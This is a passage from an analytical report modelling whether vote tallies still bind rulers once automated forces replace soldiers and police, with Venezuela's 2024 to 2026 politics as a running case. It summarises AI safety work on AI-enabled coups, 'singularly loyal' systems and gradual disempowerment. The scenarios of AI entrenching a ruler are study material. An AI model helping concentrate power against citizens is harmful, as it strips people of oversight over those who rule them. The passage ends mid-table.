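A ruler who expects a big uprising may therefore prefer the weaker army, which is the opposite of what the older argument predicts. In the example, a larger crowd lowers the army's chance of winning, and the officers stand aside once that chance is low enough. Officers in the professional army do so while it is still more likely than not to win, whereas those in the personalist army keep fighting until the crowd is close to winning outright.

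This fits Venezuela and Belarus, where senior officers owed their careers to the ruler, though the example was built to produce that pattern. The example also suggests that an opposition can win over an army by promising to leave its officers alone. A vote count can't provide that promise, and a landslide could even make officers more nervous, because a government with 67 percent of the vote has less need to bargain with them.

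### Why a bigger budget can mean weaker forces

Citizens who want to compare their numbers with the government's strength need to know both. Many countries publish their security budgets and police numbers, but Dragu and Gieczewski show that a government with higher figures can be weaker.

In their model, a ruler with wealth *W* gives the security service a budget *B*. The service spends *S* of it on protecting the ruler and steals the rest. The ruler survives with probability *αS*, where *α* is the service's competence, and can't see how much the service stole. If the ruler falls, the service loses a fraction *γ* of what it has stolen, because some of the money is safely abroad. The service's best choice is

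*S* = *B*/2 − (1 − *γ*)/(2*αγ*),

or nothing if this is negative. Even a service that would lose everything along with the ruler steals half of the budget, since there would be no point in protecting the ruler if it had nothing of its own to protect.

In Dragu and Gieczewski's full model, the ruler is unsure how competent the service is. They report that the result also holds when the ruler knows, and that case is easier to calculate. Let *W* and *α* both be 1.

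| Share of stolen money lost if the ruler falls | Ruler's budget for security | Spent on protection | Ruler's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 67% | 0.75 | 0.13 | 13% |

As the service depends less on the ruler, the ruler pays more to keep it working and gets less for the money. From the first row to the last, the budget rises by half while the chance of survival falls by half. Outsiders who saw only the budget would mistakenly think the government had become much stronger.

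If rulers differ mainly in how rich they are, a bigger budget does go with better protection. Spending can therefore still indicate how well protected a ruler is, but we have to know why a government is spending more. Dragu and Gieczewski's examples are the Stasi, which had grown rapidly through the 1980s, and the Russian army that invaded Ukraine in 2022.

This weakens the comparison on which deterrence depends. The ruler can learn from an election how many people are opposed but, like the opposition, may not know how well the security service will perform until it has to. Each side can believe the vote count and still be wrong about who would win, much like the factions in Londregan and Vindigni's model that disagreed about how many fighters a vote was worth.

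### Do modern weapons make crowds less effective?

Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, tested whether rulers with better weapons are less likely to give way to democracy. They recorded when independent countries adopted 29 military technologies, including machine guns, tanks and combat helicopters, between 1820 and 2010, and compared those dates with when countries became democracies.

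A direct comparison could mislead, because a dictator who expects an uprising has more reason to buy helicopters. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's weapons from those that other countries had adopted, giving more weight to nearby countries. Weapons that reach a country because its neighbors have them should have little to do with the threat its own ruler faces.

Research described in ScienceBlog's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* concludes that the spread of advanced weapons has held back democracy by helping autocrats suppress resistance. It found that in a given year, the autocracies with the most advanced arms were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to democratize than those with the least advanced. If the yearly chance were 2 percent with the least advanced arms, it would be 0.7 percent with the most advanced. Over thirty years,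 the chance of at least one transition would then be about 45 percent with the least advanced arms and 19 percent with the most advanced.

The finding most relevant to numbers comes from Hariri and Wingender's blog post *The Perils of Modern Arms*. They report that democratization becomes significantly more likely after resistance to the government begins, but only in countries where weapons aren't ahead of economic development. ScienceBlog reports that uprisings contributed to two-thirds of successful democratizations, so popular resistance seems to have mattered a good deal historically, but it seems to matter much less where a fairly poor country has modern arms.

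Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) repeated the analysis in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*. The main results held when they gave older weapons less weight, and when they left out any one country, decade or region. They were less sure about predicting a country's weapons from its neighbors' weapons, which works only if the neighbors' weapons affect the country's democracy solely through its own weapons. Hariri and Wingender had offered evidence that the predicted weapons were unrelated to income, trade and war. But when Sen and colleagues recalculated the statistical significance by reshuffling the data, the relationships with all three looked unlikely to be chance. Some of the estimated effect could therefore come from other causes, such as being in a region with more wars.

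The data also can't separate two effects of the machine gun. It kills more people per minute, which makes a crowd less likely to win a fight. It also lets a ruler manage with fewer soldiers, and a few hundred loyal men are easier to find than fifty thousand. In the second case, the crowd loses because the ruler no longer needs soldiers who are likely to refuse to fight it.

### What attempted coups can show about numbers

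A global game is a coordination game in which each player has slightly different information about the underlying situation. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, fitted one to records of coups in about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. In their model, the government has a strength *θ*, and a coup attempt succeeds if the share of potential participants who join is at least *θ*. If *θ* is 0.6, for example, at least 60 percent have to join. If *θ* is above 1, the attempt fails even if everyone joins.

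Joining a successful attempt brings a benefit *b*, and joining a failed one costs 1. When people's information about the government's strength is nearly perfect, everyone joins if

*θ* ≤ *b*/(1 + *b*),

and otherwise nobody does. With *b* equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. A government with a strength of 0.6 is then perfectly safe, although everyone acting together could easily bring it down. People are just unsure enough about one another that joining isn't worth the risk.

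Baker and colleagues sorted 839 attempts by strength, counting no more than one for each country and year.

| Strength of the attempt | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| Intermediate | 559 | 305 | 55% |
| Strong | 82 | 71 | 87% |

These results support the idea that numbers decide less strongly than they appear to, because nobody counted the participants. Baker and colleagues treated attempts recorded as conspiracies as weak and those recorded as popular as strong. A plot that the police discover early is likely to be recorded as a conspiracy and has no chance of succeeding, so the zero in the first row may be partly a matter of definition. People also join attempts that seem to be winning, and may later claim to have supported a winner all along. Numbers also leave much unexplained in the middle row, where 55 percent of attempts succeeded.

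Soldiers carry out most coups, so even a reliable table would be more relevant to refusal and mutiny than to crowds of voters. Baker and colleagues' model applies to any group that might overthrow a government, but their "strong" category means wide participation within the relevant coalition, which may be an officer corps.

They also used the model to estimate what would have happened if people's information had been one standard deviation more reliable. The number of successful coups barely changed from 173, while the number of strong attempts that failed fell from three to about one. Better information mostly kept people from joining hopeless attempts. This counts against the idea that revealing more about a government makes it easier to remove, but only indirectly. The model varies the reliability of what each person privately knows about the government's strength, while an election gives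 everyone the same news about its popularity.

In one estimate, governments that had done more to protect themselves against coups appeared weaker, which is consistent with Dragu and Gieczewski's warning about budgets. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because governments take such precautions when they are in danger.

### The protests that never happen

Suppose 100 incumbents lose elections. Protest would certainly remove 80 of them and could not remove the other 20, and every incumbent knows which group they are in. The 80 concede at once, so nobody protests against them. The other 20 stay in office, and every protest against them fails. Researchers who studied only the protests would conclude that protest never removes incumbents, although the threat of it had removed 80.

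A similar selection bias must affect the cases of Venezuela, Belarus and Cameroon, because they include only incumbents who chose to stay, and those incumbents are likely to have had the most reliable forces. The bias is smaller if rulers often misjudge how reliable their forces are, as Honecker did. Adding cases where incumbents quietly conceded wouldn't settle whether the number of resisters decides who holds power, because an incumbent who leaves out of respect for the rules behaves the same way as one who leaves for fear of a revolt.

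Data on attempted coups have a similar problem. Plotters usually try when they think they can win, and a government that notices a threat can buy off or dismiss the likely plotters first. The attempts on record are the ones governments failed to prevent, so their success rate doesn't show how strong an average government is.

Incumbents also choose what kind of election to hold. Higashijima, in *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box*, argues that dictators who can win support by distributing economic benefits rely less on blatant fraud. So an honest count is most likely where the ruler expects to win, and we rarely see what rulers do after an honest count they expected to lose. Venezuela in 2024 was an exception only because the opposition collected the records itself. Even there, the authorities had refused to register María Corina Machado, who had won the opposition's primary.

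Incumbents can also choose when to hold an election. In Venezuela, Rodríguez has promised one, and Machado, who returned from exile in October 2026, wants it held in 2027. Both were campaigning by early December, according to Infobae's *Machado y Rodríguez se lanzan en campaña para unas elecciones* (2026). But *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (Martinez, 2026) reported that no date had been set and that an American plan called for changes to the top court and the electoral council first. If Rodríguez can wait until she expects to win, the result will reveal little about how many people would have resisted her in the meantime.

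## The case that automated force empties the signal

Nicolás Maduro stayed in power after losing the 2024 election because his soldiers and police kept obeying him. Several recent writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a future ruler might not need the cooperation of soldiers or police. If they are right, a ruler could lose an honest election by any margin and have no reason to leave. Most of these writers write about power in general and mention elections only in passing.

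### Rulers who need nobody

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has limited what rulers can do. The report considers AI systems that surpass top human experts and can control robots able to replace soldiers. A leader could make such systems "singularly loyal" to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience might also fail, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. A new ruler could eventually replace even the people who had helped with the coup.

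Someone might be able to seize power by automating only part of an army. Davidson and colleagues point out that 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. But forces that small succeed only if the rest of the army stays out of it, so many soldiers in a partly automated army would still have to choose whether to intervene.

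They don't expect military AI to favor the ruler by default. In one of their scenarios, a head of state facing a foreign rival pushes for robots that obey the commander-in-chief. The developers are in a hurry, so they train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when an order is illegal.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), make the same point about the coalition of supporters that every dictator needs. Supporters can abandon a leader who disappoints them, but an automated army and police force designed for total loyalty could put down uprisings without their help. They add that human loyalty wavers over the years, whereas a regime could store and copy an AI system unchanged.

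*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a coup. It argues that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its security forces come from, and that those forces can refuse orders. Citizens can also revolt as a last resort. AI could weaken all three checks, partly because a state with good enough surveillance could predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government.

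Kulveit and colleagues cover elections in more detail than the other two works do. Citizens steer the state explicitly by voting, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the state's need for people's taxes, labor and military service matters more as an implicit influence. They compare a state without that need to countries that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. In such a state, democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful."

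### What happens to the vote

The 2026 essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* comes closest to Londregan and Vindigni's theory of elections. One standard explanation it gives for democracies' success is that they seldom have to fight civil wars, because any movement with a chance of winning by arms also has a chance of winning without bloodshed. Mass-produced smart weapons could break that link, because a state's ability to make weapons might no longer depend on its popularity, and robots might follow orders that soldiers would balk at. The government could then ignore mass protests, although a lone hacker or saboteur might still do it a lot of damage.

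The essay also suggests that democracy spread when guns made large numbers of ordinary men more useful than armored knights. One commenter objects that longbows, pikes and gunpowder had beaten the knights by about 1500 without bringing democracy. Another thinks democracy depends on trained fighters rather than sheer numbers, and arises when the best fighters are a class so large that a ruler needs a vote to find out how to please them. On this view, democracy's future would depend on whether the decisive weapon is a drone that a middle-class engineer can fly or an AI system that an executive owns.

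von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, reviews research on why democracies arose and why they lasted. Automation would weaken two old reasons for giving people the vote, which were to appease those who might revolt and to reward those who fought in wars. This argument is about who gets to vote, and doesn't depend on what the count reveals.

von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason democracies arose. Countries with heavily armed citizens aren't noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, still needed NATO's aircraft to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. If rulers never much feared a revolt, they have less to gain from machines that could defeat one. But private guns are a poor test of the models of self-enforcing democracy, which rely on crowds and on soldiers who refuse orders. Defenders of the fear theory also reply that a revolt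 doesn't have to be winnable to deter a ruler, as long as putting it down would be expensive.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that she mainly imagines something quieter than robot armies. In her example, Americans still vote, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. All the candidates approve of what the companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

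In Hadshar's example, the losing candidate still leaves office and nobody overrides the vote count, but the count no longer decides anything important. The models of self-enforcing democracy can't capture this failure, because they cover only whether the loser leaves office. They do apply to the other claim, that a loser with enough machines would stay.

### Machines on one side of a fight

None of these writers works through a model of elections. The calculations from here on are this report's own. They add machines to the earlier numerical examples, and all assume that the machines obey the incumbent even after a defeat.

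In Londregan and Vindigni's model, let R be the incumbent, with machines worth *M* times the whole population in a fight. If a share *s* of the population votes against R, and voters are otherwise equal as fighters, L's chance of winning is

*s*/(1 + *M*).

War reduces the winner's payoff by 1/8 and the loser's by 1/4, as before. If L's chance of winning is *p*, it will accept any policy up to 3/4 − 9*p*/8. L will therefore accept R's ideal policy of 1/2 if *p* is at most 2/9, so R must concede something only if the vote against it exceeds 2(1 + *M*)/9.

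| Strength of the machines, *M* | Vote against the incumbent above which it must concede something |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 3.5 | 100% |

If *M* is above 2.375, R can impose its ideal policy even after 75 percent vote against it. If *M* is above 3.5, R can do so even after a unanimous vote against it, so no tally constrains R.

The vote loses its influence gradually before that point. When *M* is 1, each extra percentage point against the incumbent raises L's chance of winning by only half a point, so it moves the range of acceptable policies half as far as it would without machines. The count still measures how many people support each side as accurately as ever, but those people make up a smaller part of the total force.

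As with supporters of unequal strength, the two sides could agree on the count and still fight, because they could disagree about the power of machines that nobody has used against a crowd. If 75 percent voted against R, but L thought that *M* was 0.5 and R thought that it was 4, L would put its chance of winning at 50 percent and R would put L's chance at 15 percent, which is too far apart for any settlement.

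### A revolt that can't succeed

Fearon assumes that the number of protesters needed to remove a ruler is somewhere between two and the whole population. In the example with nine citizens, the vote lets them collect 90 of the 100 in revenue every year, whether five protesters are enough or all nine are needed.

Now suppose machines raise the number to ten. Losing office was the only punishment the ruler could suffer, so the ruler keeps all 100 every year. A protest costs each citizen 1 and changes nothing, so nobody protests, and every equilibrium is dictatorial.

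The ruler could still hold an election on schedule, lose it 9–0 and publish the result. The citizens would all learn how badly the ruler had governed and see the ruler break the rules by staying. But this knowledge helps them only by making a revolt easier to coordinate, and here even a perfectly coordinated revolt fails.

The citizens' income doesn't decline as the job gets harder. It stays at 90 while the number of protesters needed rises from five to nine, then falls to zero at ten. Nor would the streets give any warning, since nobody protests at nine because the ruler pays, and nobody protests at ten because it would be useless. (If three of the nine would never act against this ruler, the drop would come sooner, once more than six protesters were needed.)

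Machines might make a revolt more dangerous without making it impossible. In Fearon's example with bad luck, a citizen with a vote would lose nothing from the extra danger until it pushed the harm from revolting past the limit of about 518, and would then lose everything at once.

### A crowd that does little harm

In Little and colleagues' model, an incumbent who refuses to leave gets 1 minus the share of citizens who protest. A government whose machines can clear the squares and do the strikers' work would suffer less from the same crowd. To include this, let the incumbent's payoff be 1 − *κρ*, where *ρ* is the share who protest and *κ* is the damage they do. In the original model, *κ* is 1. If leaving at once is worth *y*, the incumbent leaves when it expects

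*ρ* > (1 − *y*)/*κ*.

Suppose *y* is 0.4. The table uses the citizens and the noisy and precise elections from the earlier example, with a fixed protest cost of 0.5.

| Damage from protest, *κ* | Share of citizens who must protest | Noisy election: incumbent leaves below | Precise election: can citizens enforce a 50% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% of the vote | yes |
| 0.8 | 75% | 43% | yes |
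| 0.7 | 86% | 34% | yes |
| 0.65 | 92% | 23% | yes |
| 0.5 | more than everyone | never leaves | no |

As *κ* falls, the incumbent can stay in office after a noisy election with an ever smaller share of the vote. An observer might notice this over several elections, as incumbents who lost with 45 percent and then 40 percent refused to leave.

A precise election best supports majority rule, but it gives no such warning when the rule is close to failing. If everyone expects a large protest against an incumbent who narrowly lost, about 95 percent of citizens will take part. That is far more than necessary when *κ* is 1 and still enough when *κ* is 0.65. But the 50 percent rule fails when *κ* drops below about 0.63, and at 0.6 the incumbent can ignore any result.

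If no crowd could remove the incumbent, the moderate opponents in Little and colleagues' later version would stay home, and only people who detest the incumbent enough to protest anyway would turn out. A small protest after a stolen election might then look like acceptance of the result.

### When fighting is cheap as well as safe

In the model in which parties hope to win later, a party accepts elections if its chance of winning them, *p*, is at least (1 − *α*)*q*, where *q* is its chance of winning a fight and *α* is the share of the office's value that the fight would destroy. If machines give one party a 99 percent chance of winning a fight that would destroy only 2 percent of that value, the party will accept elections only if its chance of winning them is at least about 97 percent. As *q* approaches 1 and *α* approaches 0, only a party that is almost sure to win elections will accept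 them.

This result requires AI to replace workers as well as soldiers. Even a party certain to win a fight will accept elections if fighting would destroy enough of the office's value, and workers who can't defeat an army may be able to cause that much damage by striking.

One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* raises much the same issue, saying that no number of robots could secure a country's mines against a truly hostile population unless the government was willing to kill or displace nearly everyone nearby. Another commenter identifies that willingness as a crux. If they are right, *α* would depend on the ruler's conscience as well as on the machines, and would be lowest for the most brutal rulers.

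A ruler may also have to fear insiders, as in Bidner and colleagues' model. In that model, machines that can defeat any crowd would end elections only if they also protected the ruler from a coup.

### The years before the machines arrive

Citizens might see the danger coming and act while they still can. In Fearon's model, this depends on how much they know about the timing.

Suppose the nine citizens know that machines will make every ruler unbeatable ten years from now. In the ninth year, they have no future payments to protect, so nobody will accept the hardship of a protest and the ruler can keep everything. In the eighth year, they know they will get nothing in the ninth, so they don't protest then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the ruler can stop paying them today.

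If nobody knows when the machines will arrive, the effect can be the opposite. Suppose the chance is 2 percent each year, and whoever is in office when they arrive can keep 100 a year forever. At the earlier discount rate, that prize is worth 1,000. A ruler who steals this year's revenue gets 100 and then falls in a revolt, losing any chance at the prize. A ruler who gives the citizens everything and waits can expect about 153. The citizens could therefore demand all 100 a year, up from 90. They would still be willing to revolt if the ruler cheated them, because next year's payments would probably be safe.

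In this second case, the ruler governs better than ever until the machines arrive. A long record of honest government and prompt concessions would therefore be weak evidence that elections will keep binding rulers. The honesty of the vote counts might not reveal much either, because a ruler who no longer fears an honest result has less reason to falsify it.

The example leaves out the ruler's ability to bring the date forward. A ruler who expects to gain 1,000 from the machines has an obvious reason to spend any money left over from governing honestly on getting them sooner. Citizens would learn more about that danger from the ruler's purchases than from the ruler's behavior at elections, though Dragu and Gieczewski's work on security budgets suggests that they could easily misread the purchases too.

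## The case that vote tallies still matter without popular force

If machines can defeat any crowd, a vote count no longer shows who would win a fight. It might still matter for other reasons. In decision theory, information has value to people only if it could change what they do. A farmer who will harvest tomorrow whatever the weather gains nothing from an accurate forecast. Similarly, a tally can affect how a country is run only if someone with influence would act differently after a different result.

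Suppose a government is considering a grain tax and thinks there is an even chance that most people will accept it. If they do, the tax is worth 10 to the government. If they resent it, they hide their grain, and searching for it costs 5 more than the tax brings in. Without more information, the government imposes the tax, which is worth 2.5 on average. If it first holds an honest referendum and drops the tax after a no vote, it gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 5. The referendum is therefore worth 2.5 to the government.

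Machines that are good at finding hidden grain make a resented tax less costly to collect, and so make the referendum less useful.

| Worth of a resented tax | Average without a referendum | Average with a referendum | Value of the referendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| −1 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

In the last row, the government could still learn exactly how many people hate the tax, but it would impose it anyway.

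### An incumbent who wants to know

An incumbent who can't lose a fight may still care about the public, or at least want to avoid serious mistakes. One reply to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that highly centralized governments suppress dissent, encourage flattery and become delusional, and that AI probably wouldn't prevent this. A secret ballot lets citizens report on their wages and clinics without going through officials who want to please the ruler. It could also reveal discontent that surveillance misses, because people who know the government reads their messages learn to hide it.

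The difficulty is getting people to vote honestly, or at all. Londregan and Vindigni, who showed that even a rigged plebiscite can inform a government, also note that voters lose their strategic reason to take part if nobody believes a revolt could constrain the government. Opponents in their model can gain from a large no vote because it makes the government expect a harder fight and offer a better deal. A government that expects to win any fight easily doesn't have that reason to offer a better deal.

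Citizens might still vote if they think the incumbent wants to help them. A village that needs a well has good reason to tell a government that builds wells on request. But if the police use the results to decide which villages to search, opponents are safer voting yes or staying home, so incumbents would learn less from the vote the more people feared them.

Even an honest tally might change policy without changing who governs. Fearon recalls the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who thought a government was democratic if it ruled according to the people's will, and that elections were just one way of finding out what the people wanted. Fearon points out that by this definition even Hitler's regime could have been a democracy. An incumbent who lost with 30 percent of the vote could conclude that people want lower taxes, lower them, and stay in office.

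### Ruling people who won't cooperate

Citizens who can't defeat the government's forces might still make the country expensive to rule by striking, hiding what they produce, or damaging railways and power lines. An incumbent might then use the vote tally to estimate how many people would do these things.

Commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagree about how much a government with automated forces would have to fear from its citizens. One argues that the hard part of controlling territory is getting people to accept the government, and that robots are no better at this than riflemen. Guerrillas have inflicted heavy losses on stronger occupying armies. A government that shoots its own protesters is in much the same position as an occupier and, by this commenter's estimate, loses between 5 and 20 percent of the time. Governments unwilling to take that risk usually have to offer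 concessions.

The opposing view is that robots would change what a ruler wants from a country. Robots could guard the mines that supply the metal for more robots, so the ruler would not need the local people's labor or approval. The first commenter replies that insurgents could still cut off the mines unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace the inhabitants.

Another commenter points out that many modern wars aim only to destroy an enemy's ability to fight, which doesn't require governing the population. A ruler with an automated economy might settle for the same thing at home, and leave a hostile city alone as long as it couldn't threaten anything valuable. A further reply says the whole dispute depends on how many people it still takes to make and deploy the machines, and that applies to how realistic this scenario is.

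Past occupations are imperfect evidence for either side, because the occupiers lost soldiers in them. The essay cites Rudyard Kipling's poem "Arithmetic on the Frontier," in which an officer with a two-thousand-pound education is killed with a ten-rupee musket. A destroyed robot leaves no grieving family to demand that the war end. But if a homemade bomb can destroy a robot that costs a thousand times as much, insurgents still have the financial advantage Kipling described.

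If the ruler needs some cooperation, a tally could win people concessions without deciding who governs. Suppose office is worth 10 a year to the incumbent, and leaving is worth 4. Human workers produce 30 percent of the value of office, and half of them strike after a stolen election. The strike reduces the value of office by 1.5 a year, to 8.5. The incumbent still won't leave, but would give up anything worth less than 1.5 a year to end the strike. An incumbent who could predict the strike from the tally might offer concessions before it began. The commenter who stresses consent expects settlements of roughly this kind, which "look like trade."

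A ruler deciding what to offer would learn more from district results than from the national one, though. If the ruler depends on a few mines, the opinions of people who live near them matter far more than anyone else's. District results would show where to be generous, but also which hostile communities are small enough to relocate.

Sabotage depends even less on majorities, because one person can do it. Suppose one opponent in a million has the skill and nerve to cripple the power grid. In a country of ten million voters, an incumbent who wins with 60 percent has four million opponents, so the chance that at least one could do it is about 98 percent. An incumbent who loses with 40 percent has six million opponents, which raises the chance to 99.8 percent. The danger is serious in both cases, but it gives the loser hardly any more reason to leave office than it gives the winner. According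 to one reply, however, AI-run cybersecurity will probably leave hackers powerless.

People might cooperate more with an incumbent who obeys the result. According to the essay, democracies generally sustain higher tax rates than autocracies, partly because people pay more willingly for things they think of as their own. An incumbent who needs those taxes therefore has something to lose by ignoring a count, though much less if they can live on the output of automated factories.

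### The people who control the machines

The people who give the machines orders may also want to know who won the election. Suppose five officers each hold a key, and the machines stop obeying the incumbent if at least four officers refuse by withdrawing their keys. The payoffs are the same as for the ten citizens: 1 for joining a successful refusal, −2 for joining a failed one, and 0 for doing nothing. If every officer thinks each of the others has a 50 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least three of the other four refuse is 31 percent, far below the two-thirds needed to make refusing worthwhile.

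Then the incumbent loses an election under a rule that all five officers know. If each officer now thinks any other is 90 percent likely to refuse, the chance of success is about 95 percent, and each is better off refusing. The citizens' votes have given the officers a reason to act together, even though the citizens have no force.

Fearon's working paper gives a reason to doubt that such a small group needs an election. He mentions clan leaders who informally police a paramount ruler, and in his model that includes bad luck, the single group only has to say "Leave." A mass public can't simply make an announcement, so it needs ballots and an electoral commission.

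Five officers could meet to plan disobedience, so an election would help them mainly if meeting was dangerous, since an officer who proposes to disobey may be talking to an informer. A public result gives all five a reason to act on the same day without anyone having to raise the subject.

The officers would also have to want the winner to take office. Like the three citizens who took 30 each in Fearon's first model, they could keep all the ruler's payments for themselves. If the winning candidate had promised to spend that money on everyone else, the officers might see the result as a reason to keep the loser in power. The tally would still pass the value-of-information test, even though it led the officers to defy the result.

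### Rivals with machines of their own

If several people control separate forces, each may prefer an election to a war. In a model by Bidner and colleagues, elites use elections to share power by chance. They cite the view that autocrats hold multiparty elections mainly to keep insiders loyal, and the political scientist Milan Svolik's evidence that the greatest threats to rulers come from within their own regimes. Automation might not remove those threats. As one reply to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out, rulers still have to delegate, which can create powerful subordinates, and someone eventually has to succeed them.

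The tally matters here because it determines which rival takes office. The rivals use it as a lottery that none of them controls, so they needn't care why people voted as they did. But they need an honest count, because a faction that suspects rigging has little reason to wait for the next election. The arrangement could also collapse if one faction gained control of nearly all the armed machines.

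Every likely winner would also have to be acceptable to the rivals. Algeria's generals canceled an election that a party of outsiders was about to win, and Venezuela's government kept its most popular opponent off the ballot in 2024. Elections among people with private armies of machines could be close and accurately counted, but still let voters choose only among those people.

### Foreign governments and Venezuela's 2024 count

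A foreign government can use a vote tally to decide whom to recognize, whether to trade, or whether to send troops. An incumbent's machines might be able to defeat any crowd at home but not the machines of a larger country.

For the ruler in the earlier example, staying is worth 10, leaving voluntarily is worth 4, and removal by force is worth 0. If a foreign government responded to the ruler staying after a defeat with sanctions that halved the value of office, staying would be worth 5, which is still better than leaving. A 30 percent chance of a successful invasion, without sanctions, would make staying worth 7. Both threats together would make it worth only 3.5, so the ruler would leave even though the citizens could do nothing. But if the foreign government made the same threats after an honest victory, the ruler would leave whatever the result, and the tally would have no effect.

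American policy in Venezuela has followed the vote count only loosely. Garcia Cano (2026), in *Trump chose not to restore democracy in Venezuela*, reports that the United States and other countries recognized Edmundo González as the winner of the 2024 election. But after American forces seized Maduro, President Trump let the vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, take over.

Trump said the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, "doesn't have the support within, or the respect within, the country," although González had won as her stand-in. David Smilde, a Tulane University professor who studies Venezuela, thought the administration was unimpressed by the opposition's belief that removing Maduro would lead straight to democracy.

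*Trump Administration Formally Recognizes Delcy Rodriguez as Venezuela's Head of State* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that in March the State Department told a federal court in New York that Rodríguez was the only head of state who could act for Venezuela. The United States also allowed the state oil company to sell directly to American firms and later lifted its sanctions on Rodríguez, according to Global News' *U.S. lifts sanctions on Venezuela's acting president after Maduro capture*. Rodríguez had meanwhile opened the country to private investors. If recognition had depended on the tally, González would have received it. Recognition seems to have depended more on who could run the country and would cooperate with Washington, which a vote count doesn't show.

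The 2024 count still has some use as a bargaining claim. Delgado reports that Machado wanted any talks with Rodríguez to begin with recognition of that result.

Once Venezuela's top court and electoral council have changed, Washington's plan for a new vote would begin with a declaration that the presidency is vacant, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Maps Path for Venezuela to Hold New Election* (2026). Otero (2026) reports in *Rubio dice que en diciembre estarán las instituciones básicas para las elecciones* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio expects the vote in the third quarter of 2027.

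A foreign power that insists on a credible count gives that count some influence. But here that power is Washington, which also has a large say in when the vote takes place and which institutions are fit to run it. Rodríguez has reason to fear losing only if she expects Washington to enforce the result, and its treatment of González gives her reason to doubt it will.

### Machines that obey the winner

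Designers could instruct the machines to obey whoever officially wins the election. The tally would then determine who commands the force, rather than provide evidence of how strong each side already was. In Londregan and Vindigni's model, votes reveal the strength of fighters who exist whether or not anyone counts the votes. If both sides believe a count that is wrong by one percentage point, their estimates of who would win a fight are off by one point, and the range of policies they both accept moves by only about 0.01. Under a command rule, the same error in a close race could give the loser control of the entire force, and no crowd would be strong enough to correct the mistake.

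The accuracy of the count and the choice of who certifies it would therefore matter more than when people did the fighting. If Venezuela's army and police had been machines that obeyed the electoral council's declared winner, they would have obeyed Maduro in 2024, even though he had lost. After his capture, the country's high court ruled that his absence was "temporary." According to Garcia Cano, this avoided an election that the constitution requires within 30 days when a president becomes permanently unavailable. Machines that deferred to the court would have followed that ruling too.

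An incumbent facing such machines would have good reason to gain control of the few officials whose reports the machines rely on. The incumbent might also try to change the instruction, which constrains only someone who can't rewrite it.

### Reasons that never depended on force

Some reasons for counting votes have nothing to do with who would win a fight. Fearon says the standard one is accountability, meaning that politicians who can lose elections have an incentive to provide public goods and do what voters want. He says the models economists and political scientists have built over 50 years tend to support this, though how strongly depends on how well voters can connect what happens to them with what politicians did.

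Vote tallies also matter because they give citizens equal standing. Giving a billionaire and a street sweeper one vote each treats neither as entitled to rule the other. Many people would value that even if a committee of experts made slightly better decisions.

Bidner and colleagues also cite the philosopher Karl Popper, who valued elections because they let a country change its rulers without bloodshed. If no revolt could succeed, elections might be citizens' only way to change their rulers.

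These reasons for holding elections remain as strong when machines replace soldiers, but they don't explain why a defeated incumbent would obey the result. Fearon makes this criticism of research on accountability, which assumes that incumbents hold fair elections and accept the results. Accountability benefits voters, but an incumbent who has just lost may see it only as a reason to stop holding elections.

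These reasons can still affect the outcome if someone with influence believes in them. One of the five officers might refuse to serve a defeated incumbent because she thinks the voters had a right to choose, even if staying loyal would benefit her more and no crowd could punish her for it. She would need an accurate count to know whom to obey.

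## Whose cooperation automated force still needs

An officer who refuses to serve a defeated incumbent makes a difference only if the incumbent's forces can't work without her. Much of the disagreement about elections under automated force is about how many people's cooperation those forces will still need.

A force depends on several tasks, and it stops if any one of them stops. The relevant number is therefore the size of the smallest group that could halt the force by refusing. Suppose a government has 10,000 riot police and needs 7,000 to control the capital. It fails if 3,001 refuse. The government then replaces the police with machines, which need people for three tasks.

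| Task | People employed | People needed | Refusals that would stop the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the machines remotely | 500 | 350 | 151 |
| Repairing them | 200 | 120 | 81 |
| Updating the software | 30 | 10 | 21 |

The smallest group has fallen from 3,001 police to 21 engineers. Each engineer has far more power than a police officer had, but the government can choose engineers much more carefully. Even if 90 percent of the country voted against it, the government could probably find ten loyal engineers, but finding 7,000 loyal police would be much harder. A vote count is also a poorer guide to the behavior of a few hand-picked engineers than to that of thousands of police.

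The engineers' refusal would also take longer to have an effect. Remotely controlled machines stop when their operators walk out, but they might patrol for months without a software update, which gives the government time to hire other engineers.

### What the software does and what people still do

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems from six countries.

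| System | Country | What the software does | What people do |
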